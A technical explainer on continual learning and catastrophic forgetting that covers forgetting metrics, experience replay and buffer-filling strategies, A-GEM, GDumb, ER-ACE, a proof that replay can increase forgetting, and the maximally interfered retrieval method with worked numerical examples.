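# Replay and regularisation methods for continual learning: how maximally interfered retrieval and Learning without Forgetting work and compare

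## How forgetting arises and how it is measured

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time, without retraining it from scratch on everything. For example, a photo classifier that learned birds and dogs last year may have to learn ships and guitars this year. Neural networks do this badly because they store what they learn in one shared set of numbers, called weights, and ordinary training on new data changes those weights without accounting for the earlier data. This usually causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on the earlier data. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note that practitioners in industry tend to avoid the problem by periodically retraining on all their data, which takes a lot of computation.

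McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a small network that learned the "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1) and then the "twos". After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in models of human memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, wrote that these two papers are generally credited with bringing the problem to the field's attention. Robins (1995) studied rehearsal, a remedy still in use, which mixes old items back into training.

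Forgetting comes from the order in which the network sees the examples, not from the network being too small. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

### What one training step does to old data

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of weights would raise it fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the size of the step), and $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ for the gradients of the loss on new and old data. A step on the new data alone is

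$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}.$$

For a small step, the old loss changes by approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^{+}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, (g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}),$$

with an error of order $\eta^2$, as Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Take a model with only two weights, an old gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. If the new gradient is (3, 1), the dot product is 7 and the old loss falls by about 0.07: learning the new data has helped with the old. If the new gradient is (−3, 1), the dot product is −5 and the old loss rises by about 0.05. Opposed gradients cause harm, and perpendicular ones leave the old loss roughly where it was.

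*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses the term transfer when the gradients on two examples have a positive dot product, and interference when the dot product is negative. Both are symmetric, because the order of the examples doesn't change the dot product. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use the sign of the dot product as a practical test. They compute the gradient on a few stored examples of each old task and take its dot product with the gradient for the proposed step. If the result is negative, the step is expected to worsen performance on that task. The test relies on small steps and on stored examples that represent the old data well.

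The formula gives almost no first-order increase in the old loss for the first step on a new task, because a model that has just finished learning the old data is near a minimum of that loss, where the gradient is close to zero. As training moves the weights away from the minimum, the old gradient grows, and further steps in the same direction raise the old loss. Forgetting accumulates over many such steps. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the effects of these small changes on old tasks would mostly cancel out, but the experiments of 1989 and 1990 showed that they do not.

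*Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion classification from recordings of brain activity, also found this kind of conflict. It treated each new person as a task and compared the gradients of successive tasks. The gradients still conflicted when a penalty limited changes to important weights.

Setting the learning rate to zero would stop all forgetting, but it would also stop all learning. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability is the preservation of old knowledge and plasticity is the capacity to learn new knowledge. Giving each task its own weights avoids interference but also prevents transfer between tasks, because both occur through shared weights.

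The methods in this report fall into two families. Replay methods train on old examples, stored or generated, along with the new ones, so that gradients from old examples contribute to every step. The simplest is experience replay (ER), which draws stored examples at random. Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR, 2019) instead picks the stored examples whose loss the next step would increase most. Regularisation methods add a term to the loss that penalises change. Learning without Forgetting (LwF, 2016) uses distillation to penalise changes in the network's outputs, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights.

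### What the model has to answer, and how often it sees the data

Researchers usually split the data stream into blocks called tasks, such as "birds and dogs" followed by "ships and guitars". The difficulty of the sequence depends heavily on what the model must do at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguished three settings on this basis, which have since become standard. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with these same four classes.

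In the task-incremental setting, each test photo comes with its task number, so for a photo from task 1 the model only has to choose between bird and dog. In the class-incremental setting, the model does not receive the task number and must choose among all four classes, including pairs such as dog and guitar that were never in the same training task. In the domain-incremental setting, the labels stay the same but the inputs change. The second task again consists of birds and dogs, now blurred or in different light, and the model does not receive the task number.

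These settings use different designs for the output layer, the last part of the network, which turns its internal features into one score per class. When task numbers are available, each task can have its own output layer. Training on ships and guitars then doesn't change the bird-and-dog layer, so forgetting can come only from changes to the features the tasks share. Each task could even have its own network, which would prevent forgetting entirely, so the challenge in this setting is to do better than that wasteful solution. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, argue that the task number reveals a lot about the correct class, since it would identify the class by itself if each task had only one.

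A class-incremental model normally has one output layer shared by all classes. When it trains only on ships and guitars after learning birds and dogs, each step raises the scores for the new classes and lowers the scores for the old ones. The model comes to assign nearly every input to the newest classes, which is called recency bias.

Experiments also differ in how often the model sees each example. In multi-pass training, all the data for the current task stay available and the model goes through them many times. In the online setting, data arrive in small batches, often of ten images, and each batch is discarded after use except for any examples the method stores. *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval* (Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues, 2019) allows several training steps on a batch before moving to the next, so online training can involve more than one update per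 batch. Some methods also need to be told when one task ends and the next begins, information that a realistic data stream may not provide.

Extra passes over the data help a model learn but can also make it forget more. In 2017 Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network with no protection against forgetting on twenty tasks of handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each task. With one pass per task, its final average accuracy was 53%, and accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 8 points since the network learned them. With five passes, final accuracy was 43% and the average drop was 40 points. When the data from all tasks was shuffled together, five passes instead of one raised the same network's accuracy from 83% to 89%. Low forgetting in an online test may therefore be partly due to incomplete learning. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online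 Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) found that online methods commonly underfit, meaning that they do not fully learn their training data.

### Benchmarks and reference points

Most of the image experiments in later sections use one of six benchmarks:

- Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five tasks of two digits each.
- Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task and scrambles the pixels, with a different fixed scrambling for each task.
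- Split CIFAR-10 divides ten classes of small colour photographs, such as animals and vehicles, into five tasks.
- Split CIFAR-100 does the same with 100 classes, most often as 20 tasks of five classes with 2,500 training images per task, though some studies use 10 tasks of ten.
- Split MiniImageNet has 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection, at 84 by 84 pixels, in 20 tasks of five.
- CORe50 contains 164,866 images of 50 household objects, which Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017), in *CORe50*, filmed in 11 sessions with varying backgrounds and lighting; one version introduces new objects batch by batch, and another shows all 50 objects under new conditions.

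Accuracy on any of these means little without two reference points. The floor is fine-tuning, which trains on each new task with no protection against forgetting, and the target is joint training, which uses all the data together. In the 2021 tests by Mai and colleagues on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, fine-tuning ended at 3.7% and joint training at 49.7%. The 3.7% is consistent with a model that always answers with one of the last five classes, which gets nineteen of the twenty tasks completely wrong and so cannot score above 5%.

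The reference accuracy against which a continual learner is judged depends on the training budget. The joint figure of 49.7% came from 70 passes over the data. In 2023, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained their reference model on a shuffled stream with the same online procedure as experience replay, and it reached 35.3%. An online method that scores 30% is 19.7 points below the first figure but only 5.3 points below the second.

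The gap between floor and target also varies widely with training details, even on one dataset. On the version of CORe50 with fixed objects and changing conditions, Lomonaco and Maltoni found in 2017 that fine-tuning fell only modestly short of training on all data so far, provided they tuned the learning rate and stopped early. Mai and colleagues, training a different network online in 2021, measured 14.0% accuracy for fine-tuning and 51.7% for joint training.

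### Average accuracy and average forgetting

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. After all $T$ tasks, average accuracy is

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j},$$

and average forgetting, in the form that Chaudhry and colleagues introduced, is

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big).$$

In words, forgetting is the drop on each earlier task from its best past accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all tasks except the last, which the model has had no chance to forget. Suppose a model goes through three tasks with these accuracies, in per cent:

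| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 60 | 88 | |
| After training on task 3 | 40 | 70 | 92 |

The average accuracy across the bottom row is (40 + 70 + 92) / 3 = 67.3. Accuracy on task 1 dropped from 90 to 40, a loss of 50 points, and on task 2 from 88 to 70, a loss of 18. Average forgetting is (50 + 18) / 2 = 34 points.

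Published forgetting scores do not all follow this formula, and this alone makes comparing them across papers risky. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy with the accuracy right after learning the task instead of the best accuracy. This gives −34 here, but its size differs from the forgetting score whenever a later task temporarily improves an earlier one. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues divide by the number of all tasks, including the last, which would change the 34 to 22.7.

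A low forgetting score can also mean that the model learned little. For example, a model might score 90 on task 1, then 88 and 30 on tasks 1 and 2 after training on task 2, and finally 87, 29 and 25 on all three tasks. Its average forgetting is 2 points, compared with 34 for the earlier model, but its average accuracy is only 47. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure to learn new tasks intransigence. They measure it by subtracting the continual learner's accuracy on the newest task from that of a jointly trained model. If joint training reached 93 on task 3, intransigence would be 68 points for this model and 1 point for the earlier one.

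Methods that reduce forgetting can also learn less of new tasks. Singh and colleagues tested orthogonal gradient descent, which removes from each update any component along stored gradients from old tasks, making its dot product with them zero. After training on all five Split MNIST tasks, it had 99.9% accuracy on the first task but 42.7% on the fifth, where training without this protection reached 91.0%. Mai and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2021 for LwF's low forgetting in online tests, saying that distillation constrained the model so strongly that it learned less of the new tasks. The 2023 comparison by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggests that this is not inevitable, since adding distillation to replay did not reduce final accuracy.

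In class-incremental learning, accuracy on old classes can fall because the model has more classes to choose from, as well as because it has forgotten. After task 1 the model chooses between bird and dog, and after task 2 it chooses among four classes. If it now labels a bird "ship", the bird counts as forgotten, even if the model can still tell birds from dogs. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, tried to separate the two effects with a measure they call cumulative forgetting. For each point in the sequence, they take all the classes the model had seen by then, test later versions of the model on those classes, and allow only those classes as answers, so the number of options stays fixed as training continues.

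On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 20 stored images per class, the usual measure gave 28.8 points of forgetting and the cumulative measure gave 0.4. With two stored images per class, the figures were 81.6 and 4.0. The paper concludes that forgetting is not the main cause of poor class-incremental performance. That is a fair reading for models with a replay buffer, but the cumulative measure leaves out confusions between old and new classes, which users of the classifier would notice.

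Later evidence suggests that much of the accuracy loss occurs in the output layer. In their 2023 tests on Split CIFAR-100, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues froze each trained network and trained a new output layer on all the training data. Before this change, experience replay had reached 28.2% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for the reference network trained on shuffled data. With new output layers, the two reached 44.9% and 45.8%, so sequential training had left the features beneath the output layer almost intact.

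## Experience replay from a small buffer

Experience replay (ER) keeps a fixed number of old training examples in a buffer and mixes a few of them into every training step. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, ran it online as a loop of four steps:

1. Receive a batch of ten new examples.
2. Draw ten examples at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on all twenty together.
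4. Decide which of the new examples to store, and which stored ones to overwrite.

Step 3 averages the gradient on the new examples and the gradient on the replayed ones. In the notation of the previous section, with $g_{\text{old}}$ now computed on the ten replayed examples, the loss on those examples changes by approximately

$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\left(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \|g_{\text{old}}\|^2\right).$$

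The squared length $\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2$ is never negative, so it can only lower the old loss. The old loss rises only if the new gradient opposes the old one strongly enough to outweigh this reduction.

Replay methods differ in what they store (step 4), which stored examples they retrieve (step 2) and how they use them (step 3). ER stores and retrieves examples at random and simply trains on the ones it retrieves. MIR changes only how examples are retrieved.

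### Filling the buffer at random

ER usually fills its buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example in the stream the same chance of a place without knowing how long the stream will be. Let $M$ be the number of slots. When the $n$th example arrives:

- If a slot is free, store the example there.
- Otherwise, draw a whole number $i$ at random from 1 to $n$. If $i \le M$, overwrite slot $i$ with the new example. If not, discard the new example.

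Once the buffer is full, the $n$th example enters with probability $M/n$. Earlier examples turn out to have the same probability of still being there. Suppose this holds after $n$ examples. The next example enters with probability $M/(n+1)$ and overwrites one of the $M$ slots at random, so any particular stored example disappears with probability $1/(n+1)$ and survives with probability $n/(n+1)$. The chance that an earlier example is in the buffer is now

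$$\frac{M}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{M}{n+1},$$

which is also the chance for the newest one.

Split CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. With $M = 1{,}000$, each image has a 2% chance of being in the buffer at the end of the stream, which leaves about 10 images for each of the 100 classes. After the first two tasks, when only ten classes have appeared, the buffer holds about 100 images per class.

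Random storage can leave some classes out of a tiny buffer. With 100 slots for 100 classes, there is an average of one image per class, but about 37 classes would have none. Chaudhry and colleagues saw early classes drop out this way in 2019. They compared reservoir sampling with a ring buffer, which reserves equal space for each class and keeps its most recent examples. On a 17-task version of Split CIFAR-100, with task numbers available at test time and one slot per class, the ring buffer reached 56.2% accuracy and reservoir sampling 53.1%. With 13 slots per class, reservoir sampling reached 68.5%, compared with 64.3% for the ring buffer and 68.3% for a model trained on all tasks together. One likely reason reservoir sampling did better with the larger buffer is that a ring buffer leaves slots empty until their classes arrive. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with reservoir sampling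 and switching to reserved space once any class has only one image left.

Small buffers also work outside image classification. In the reinforcement-learning study *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), some forgetting occurred only with the smallest buffer, which held about 1 in 200 past experiences.

### Why memorising the buffer does little harm

The model memorises the images in the buffer, but *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) noted that replay still improves accuracy on old images outside it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had dismissed direct training on stored examples in 2017 because they expected the model to overfit to them. In the Split CIFAR-100 example above, the model would train about 50 times on an image that entered the buffer early and stayed. Multi-pass training raises this number much further, to about 5,000 for an early image on Split CIFAR-10 with 500 slots, according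 to *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020).

Chaudhry and colleagues looked for the reason using two tasks of handwritten digits, the second rotated relative to the first, and a buffer of ten images, one per digit. The network had 85% accuracy on the first task when it finished learning it. Further training on the ten stored images alone reduced this to 40% because the network overfitted them. When the network trained on the stored images and the second task together, it did better on the first task than a network without a buffer, whatever the angle of rotation. The researchers think the second task's data acts as a regulariser, keeping the network from overfitting the stored images.

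This protection depends on the tasks being reasonably compatible. At the most extreme rotation, where an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, training on both sets gave 30% accuracy on the first task, compared with 40% from training on the stored images alone.

### Storing examples with different gradients

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019) proposed gradient-based sample selection (GSS), a more deliberate way to fill the buffer, in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*. GSS starts from the dot-product test, by which a step along the new gradient $g$ is, to first order, safe for old example $i$ if $g \cdot g_i \ge 0$. Each old example therefore rules out half of all directions, and the safe directions form a cone. A buffer can enforce only $M$ of these conditions, which leaves a wider cone that includes some harmful directions, so the best buffer is the one with the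 narrowest cone.

The width of such a cone is hard to compute, so GSS minimises a substitute, the sum of the cosines between the gradients of stored examples:

$$\min_{\mathcal M}\ \sum_{i,j\in\mathcal M}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a low sum means a varied buffer.

Solving this exactly is slow for large buffers, so the practical version is greedy. It finds the highest cosine similarity between the new example's gradient and those of a few random stored examples, then adds 1 to get a score $c$ between 0 and 2. Once the buffer is full, GSS discards any new example with a score of 1 or more. For each other new example, it picks a stored candidate with probability proportional to the candidate's score $C_i$, and replaces it with probability $C_i/(C_i + c)$. For example,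 a new example with a score of 0.5 replaces a candidate with a score of 1.5 three times out of four.

In the 2019 tests on a reduced Split MNIST, with 300 stored images, greedy GSS reached 82.6% accuracy, against 37.5% for random selection. Later comparisons have been much less favourable. With 5,000 stored images on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, Mai and colleagues measured 11.3% for GSS in 2021 and 17.0% for ER with reservoir sampling. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) points out that GSS does not balance the classes and still chooses partly at random which examples to overwrite. The greedy version also never updates a stored example's score, although the example's gradient changes as the weights change. GSS may still have an advantage when some classes are rare in the stream, since reservoir sampling would store few examples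 of them. Split CIFAR-100 doesn't test this because it has the same number of images in every class.

### Using the buffer as a constraint

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 2017 method, does not train on the buffer at all. It corrects any step that fails their sign test. As *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) sets out, GEM looks for the vector $\tilde g$ closest to the new gradient $g$ that does not conflict with the gradient $g_k$ of any old task:

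$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\|g-\tilde g\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g\cdot g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every old task } k.$$

This requires a gradient for every old task and the solution of a small optimisation problem at each step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) introduced a cheaper version, averaged GEM (A-GEM), with a single reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a random batch of stored examples. If $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, A-GEM uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise it removes the conflicting part:

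$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}}.$$

The single constraint protects only the average loss on old tasks, so one of them can get worse while another improves.

A two-weight example shows how A-GEM differs from ER. Take $g_{\text{ref}} = (2, 1)$, $g = (-1, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The dot product is −1, so A-GEM steps against the corrected gradient (−0.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$, and the old loss does not change. ER steps against the average of the two gradients, (0.5, 1), and the old loss falls by 0.02. However, ER learns the new data more slowly, reducing its loss by 0.005, compared with 0.018 under A-GEM.

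A-GEM can therefore prevent a step from doing further damage, but it has no term that repairs earlier damage, and the buffer has no influence on the step when the gradients agree. Chaudhry and colleagues found in 2019 that A-GEM did not fully learn even the examples in its own buffer. In their task-incremental tests on Split CIFAR-100 with 13 images per class, it still reached 63.1% accuracy, well above fine-tuning at 40.6%. In the 2021 class-incremental tests, Mai and colleagues gave it 5,000 stored images, and it reached 3.6%, no better than fine-tuning.

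### Training on the buffer alone

A replay method learns from both the buffer and the rest of the stream, and we can't tell from its accuracy how much each contributes. GDumb, which Prabhu, Torr and Dokania introduced in 2020, is a useful control for this. It only collects examples while the stream runs, keeping the classes balanced, and trains a network from scratch on the buffer when a prediction is needed. If a continual learner with the same buffer scores below GDumb, training only on the stored examples would have given better accuracy.

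In the 2021 tests on Split CIFAR-100, with a buffer of 5,000 images, GDumb reached 22.1%, ahead of MIR at 18.2% and ER at 17.0%. Mai and colleagues concluded that the result raises concerns about progress in the field. The concern is fair, but the methods did not use equal amounts of computation. GDumb makes many passes over its buffer and has to retrain to produce an up-to-date model after the buffer changes. It also failed on the domain-incremental version of CORe50, where every task contains all the classes and a balanced buffer helps less.

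GDumb's published results also benefited from data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, wrote that GDumb's lead over ER disappears when ER uses augmentation too. Their own Split CIFAR-10 results don't fully support this claim, since with 1,000 stored images GDumb reached 61.3% and ER with augmentation reached 49.4%.

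### Why replay still favours new classes

Replay reduces recency bias without removing it, and the reason lies in the usual classification loss. The softmax function turns the score $s_i$ of each class $i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For an image whose correct class is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i - \mathbb 1[i=y],$$

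where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Moving against this derivative raises the score of the correct class and lowers the score of every other class, in proportion to the probability the model gave that class.

Training on a photo of a ship therefore lowers the "bird" score. The step changes the output weights for "bird" by this derivative times the photo's features, which are never negative in the networks that Mai and colleagues tested. So it also lowers the "bird" score of any other photo that shares active features with the ship, including a photo of a bird.

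Photos of birds replayed from the buffer raise the score again, but they are rare. In the last task of Split CIFAR-100, each step uses ten new images from five classes and ten replayed images from about 95 old classes, which is on average two images per new class and roughly 0.1 per old class. One training image in 190 raises the score of a given old class, and the rest lower it. These effects balance only when the average probability the model gives each class equals that class's share of the training images, which is 10% for a new class and about 0.5% for an old one. When the model can't tell what an image shows, it will favour each new class over each old one by 19 to 1.

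Mai and colleagues measured the result in 2021 with 5,000 stored images. At the end of training, they sorted the answers for the 9,500 test images from old classes:

| | Correct | Wrong old class | One of the five new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 0 | 0 | 9,500 |
| ER | 1,379 | 2,269 | 5,852 |
| MIR | 1,400 | 2,770 | 5,330 |

ER assigned 62% of the old-class images to new classes, MIR 56% and A-GEM all of them. (The paper gives 72% for ER and 66% for MIR, but these are shares of the misclassified images.) MIR's better retrieval reduced the bias towards new classes but hardly changed the number of correct answers in this analysis. It assigned 522 fewer images than ER to new classes and 501 more to the wrong old class.

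The same study found larger output weights for new classes than for old ones. ER's accuracy rose from 17.0% to 27.6% when the output layer was replaced with a rule that picks the class whose stored images have the most similar average features. This is consistent with the 2023 finding that retraining the output layer alone recovers much of the lost accuracy.

### Changing the loss on new images

Caccia and colleagues proposed a small change to the loss, called ER with asymmetric cross-entropy (ER-ACE). Write $L(X, C)$ for the usual loss on images $X$ when the softmax includes only the classes in $C$. ER-ACE minimises

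$$L(X_{\text{replayed}},\, C_{\text{old}}\cup C_{\text{current}}) + L(X_{\text{new}},\, C_{\text{current}}),$$

where $C_{\text{current}}$ contains the classes in the incoming batch and $C_{\text{old}}$ the other classes seen so far. New photos of ships and guitars now only teach the model to tell ships from guitars. They have no direct effect on the "bird" and "dog" scores, because those scores are not in their softmax. The model learns to tell ships from birds through the replayed images, which include ships once some of them have entered the buffer.

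On Split CIFAR-100 with 10,000 stored images, the 2022 paper reports 25.8% accuracy for ER-ACE and 19.8% for ER, using the same amount of computation. A model trained on shuffled data with the same computation reached 28.3%. On Split MiniImageNet, ER-ACE raised accuracy from 18.2% to 22.7%. ER-ACE doesn't need information about when tasks change, and it also beat ER when one task blended gradually into the next.

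Class imbalance may be only part of what ER-ACE corrects. Caccia and colleagues argue that images of a new class at first produce features close to those of old classes, and that the ordinary loss then abruptly moves the old classes' features to make room. To separate this effect from class imbalance, they replayed enough images on Split CIFAR-10 for every class to appear equally often in training. With 200 stored images, ER still reached only 21.0%, while SS-IL, a related method that also keeps old classes out of the loss on new images, reached 30.3%. With 1,000 stored images, ER reached 37.8% and SS-IL 39.1%, so a larger buffer alone seems to repair most of this disruption.

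### When replay increases forgetting

Recent work on language models generally finds that replay helps. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replay limits forgetting during reinforcement learning. In one stress test, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that a small amount of replay reduced a loss of 72.9 points to 39.6. But Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Replay can provably increase forgetting* that replay can make forgetting worse, even when the data is noiseless and a single set of weights solves every task.

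Their model is linear regression, where the prediction for an input $x$ is the dot product $x\cdot w$ with a weight vector $w$. Each task has fewer independent examples than there are weights, so many weight vectors fit it perfectly. Training starts from zero weights and continues on each task until the error is zero. Gradient descent then ends at the solution closest to where it started:

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \|w - w_{t-1}\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_t w = y_t,$$

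where the rows of $X_t$ are the task's inputs and $y_t$ holds the correct outputs. Forgetting is the squared error on earlier tasks, summed over each task's examples and averaged over the tasks.

The counterexample needs only three inputs:

$$x_1 = (1, 0, 0),\qquad x_2 \approx (0.354,\, 0.354,\, 0.866),\qquad x_3 = (0, 0, 1).$$

The first task contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second contains only $x_3$. The correct outputs are 0, 0 and −0.378, and the weights (0, 0.926, −0.378) produce them exactly. The weights start at zero, which already fits the first task. Training on $x_3$ changes only the third weight, giving (0, 0, −0.378). The prediction for $x_1$ is still correct, but the prediction for $x_2$ is now −0.327 instead of 0, a squared error of 0.107.

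If the model replays $x_2$ during the second task, the closest weights that fit both $x_2$ and $x_3$ are (0.463, 0.463, −0.378). These weights remove the error on $x_2$, but they raise the prediction for $x_1$, which is not in the buffer, from 0 to 0.463. The squared error on $x_1$ is now 0.214, twice the error on $x_2$ without replay.

The damage grows if $x_1$ is common and $x_2$ is rare. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues build a sequence of $T$ tasks in which $x_1$ appears in every task but the last and $x_2$ appears in only one. Without replay, average forgetting is $0.107/(T-1)$ and vanishes as the sequence gets longer. With $x_2$ replayed in the last task, it stays at 0.214. (The paper prints a smaller constant for the replay case because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the theorem.)

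An adversary chose the replayed example here, but the paper also constructs pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly drawn examples increases forgetting on average. In the three-dimensional version, replaying one random example raises expected forgetting by at least 40%, though from a low starting level. But replay can't cause forgetting in this model if there would be none without it, and replaying enough examples eliminates forgetting. In the example above, replaying both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be enough.

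The experiments with neural networks show a similar pattern on a small scale. On Split MNIST, a network that learned 0 versus 1 and then 6 versus 7 benefited from any amount of replay. When it learned 0 versus 6 and then 1 versus 7, replaying two images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. These tests gave the replayed images as much total weight as the whole batch of 32 new ones, so when two images were replayed, each counted as much as 16 new ones. The tests also scored the first task only on its own two classes, so they did not measure confusion between old and new classes.

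The evidence that replay helps is strong for buffers of hundreds or thousands of images, so none of this is a reason to avoid it there. However, *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows, in another simplified model, that memorised noise can outgrow the useful signal from an old task even when all the old data is replayed. For small buffers, the practical lesson of the counterexample is to replay a varied set of examples and to measure forgetting on old data outside the buffer, since replay would have looked completely successful from the error on $x_2$ alone. The step on $x_3$ harms only $x_2$, so a rule that replays the single most harmed example, as MIR would with one retrieval slot, would choose $x_2$ and increase forgetting.

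## How maximally interfered retrieval chooses examples to replay

Random retrieval from the buffer uses part of every training step on examples that the new batch leaves unharmed or even helps. Aljundi and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is wasteful. Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) instead takes a trial step on the new batch, finds the stored examples that this step harms most, and then takes the real step on the new batch and those examples together.

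### One training step

With weights $\theta$, learning rate $\eta$ and new-batch gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ as before, each step of MIR works as follows:

1. Receive a batch of new examples.
2. Compute the weights that a step on this batch alone would give. This is the virtual update, $\theta^v = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$.
3. Draw $C$ candidates at random from the buffer.
4. Compute the loss on each candidate with the current weights and with the virtual weights.
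5. Keep the $B$ candidates whose loss rises most.
6. Discard the virtual weights and take one real step from $\theta$ on the new batch and the $B$ retrieved examples together.
7. Update the buffer with the new examples by reservoir sampling.

If $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the loss on a stored example $x$, the score in steps 4 and 5 is

$$s_1(x) = \ell(x;\theta^v) - \ell(x;\theta).$$

A high score marks an example whose gradient opposes the new batch's gradient, by the small-step formula given earlier. MIR finds these examples without computing a separate gradient for each candidate, because it needs only the two losses. None of the steps requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins.

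A second version of the score also counts earlier damage. It keeps the lowest loss $\ell^*(x)$ so far recorded for each stored example, and subtracts that instead of the current loss if it is lower:

$$s_2(x) = \ell(x;\theta^v) - \min\big(\ell(x;\theta),\, \ell^*(x)\big).$$

Suppose the model once had a loss of 0.1 on an image, now has 0.8, and would have 0.9 after the virtual update. Then $s_1$ is only 0.1 but $s_2$ is 0.8, so ranking by $s_2$ would prioritise an image the model has already largely forgotten. The record of past losses is incomplete, since MIR updates it only when an image is a candidate. In the 2019 experiments, $s_2$ did better in validation on the two MNIST benchmarks, and $s_1$ did better on Split CIFAR-10.

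The random candidates in step 3 reduce computation, since MIR evaluates losses for only $C$ examples instead of the whole buffer. They also add variety. If MIR searched the whole buffer, it could choose nearly the same examples at every step while the new data stayed similar. It could also fill the batch with near-duplicates, because it scores each example independently of the others.

The size of the candidate set, $C$, controls how selective MIR is. When $C = B$, MIR is the same as random replay, and when $C$ equals the buffer size, it searches the whole buffer. Aljundi and colleagues tried 30, 50, 100 and 150 candidates and chose 50, from which MIR kept ten. In a buffer of 1,000 images, each image then has a 5% chance of being a candidate at any step, so MIR usually misses the most harmed image in the buffer and replays the most harmed fifth of a random sample.

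### A worked example

Logistic regression is a classifier with two possible labels, 0 and 1. It computes $z = w\cdot x$ from the weights $w$ and the input $x$, and gives label 1 the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With the same logarithmic loss as before, the gradient for an example with label $y$ is $(p-y)\,x$.

Let the weights be (1, 0) and the learning rate 1, and let the new example be $x = (1, 1)$ with label 0. Then $z = 1$, so the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.731. The gradient is (0.731, 0.731), and the virtual weights are (0.269, −0.731). The buffer holds four examples:

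| Stored example | Label | Loss now | Loss after virtual update | Score $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.313 | 0.864 | +0.550 |
| b = (1, −1) | 1 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0 |
| c = (−1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.313 | 0.743 | +0.429 |
| d = (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.974 | 0.439 | −0.535 |

The scores come from unrounded losses. With $B = 2$ and all four examples as candidates, MIR replays a and c. A rule that replayed the examples with the highest current loss would choose d first, even though the update on $x$ already lowers d's loss.

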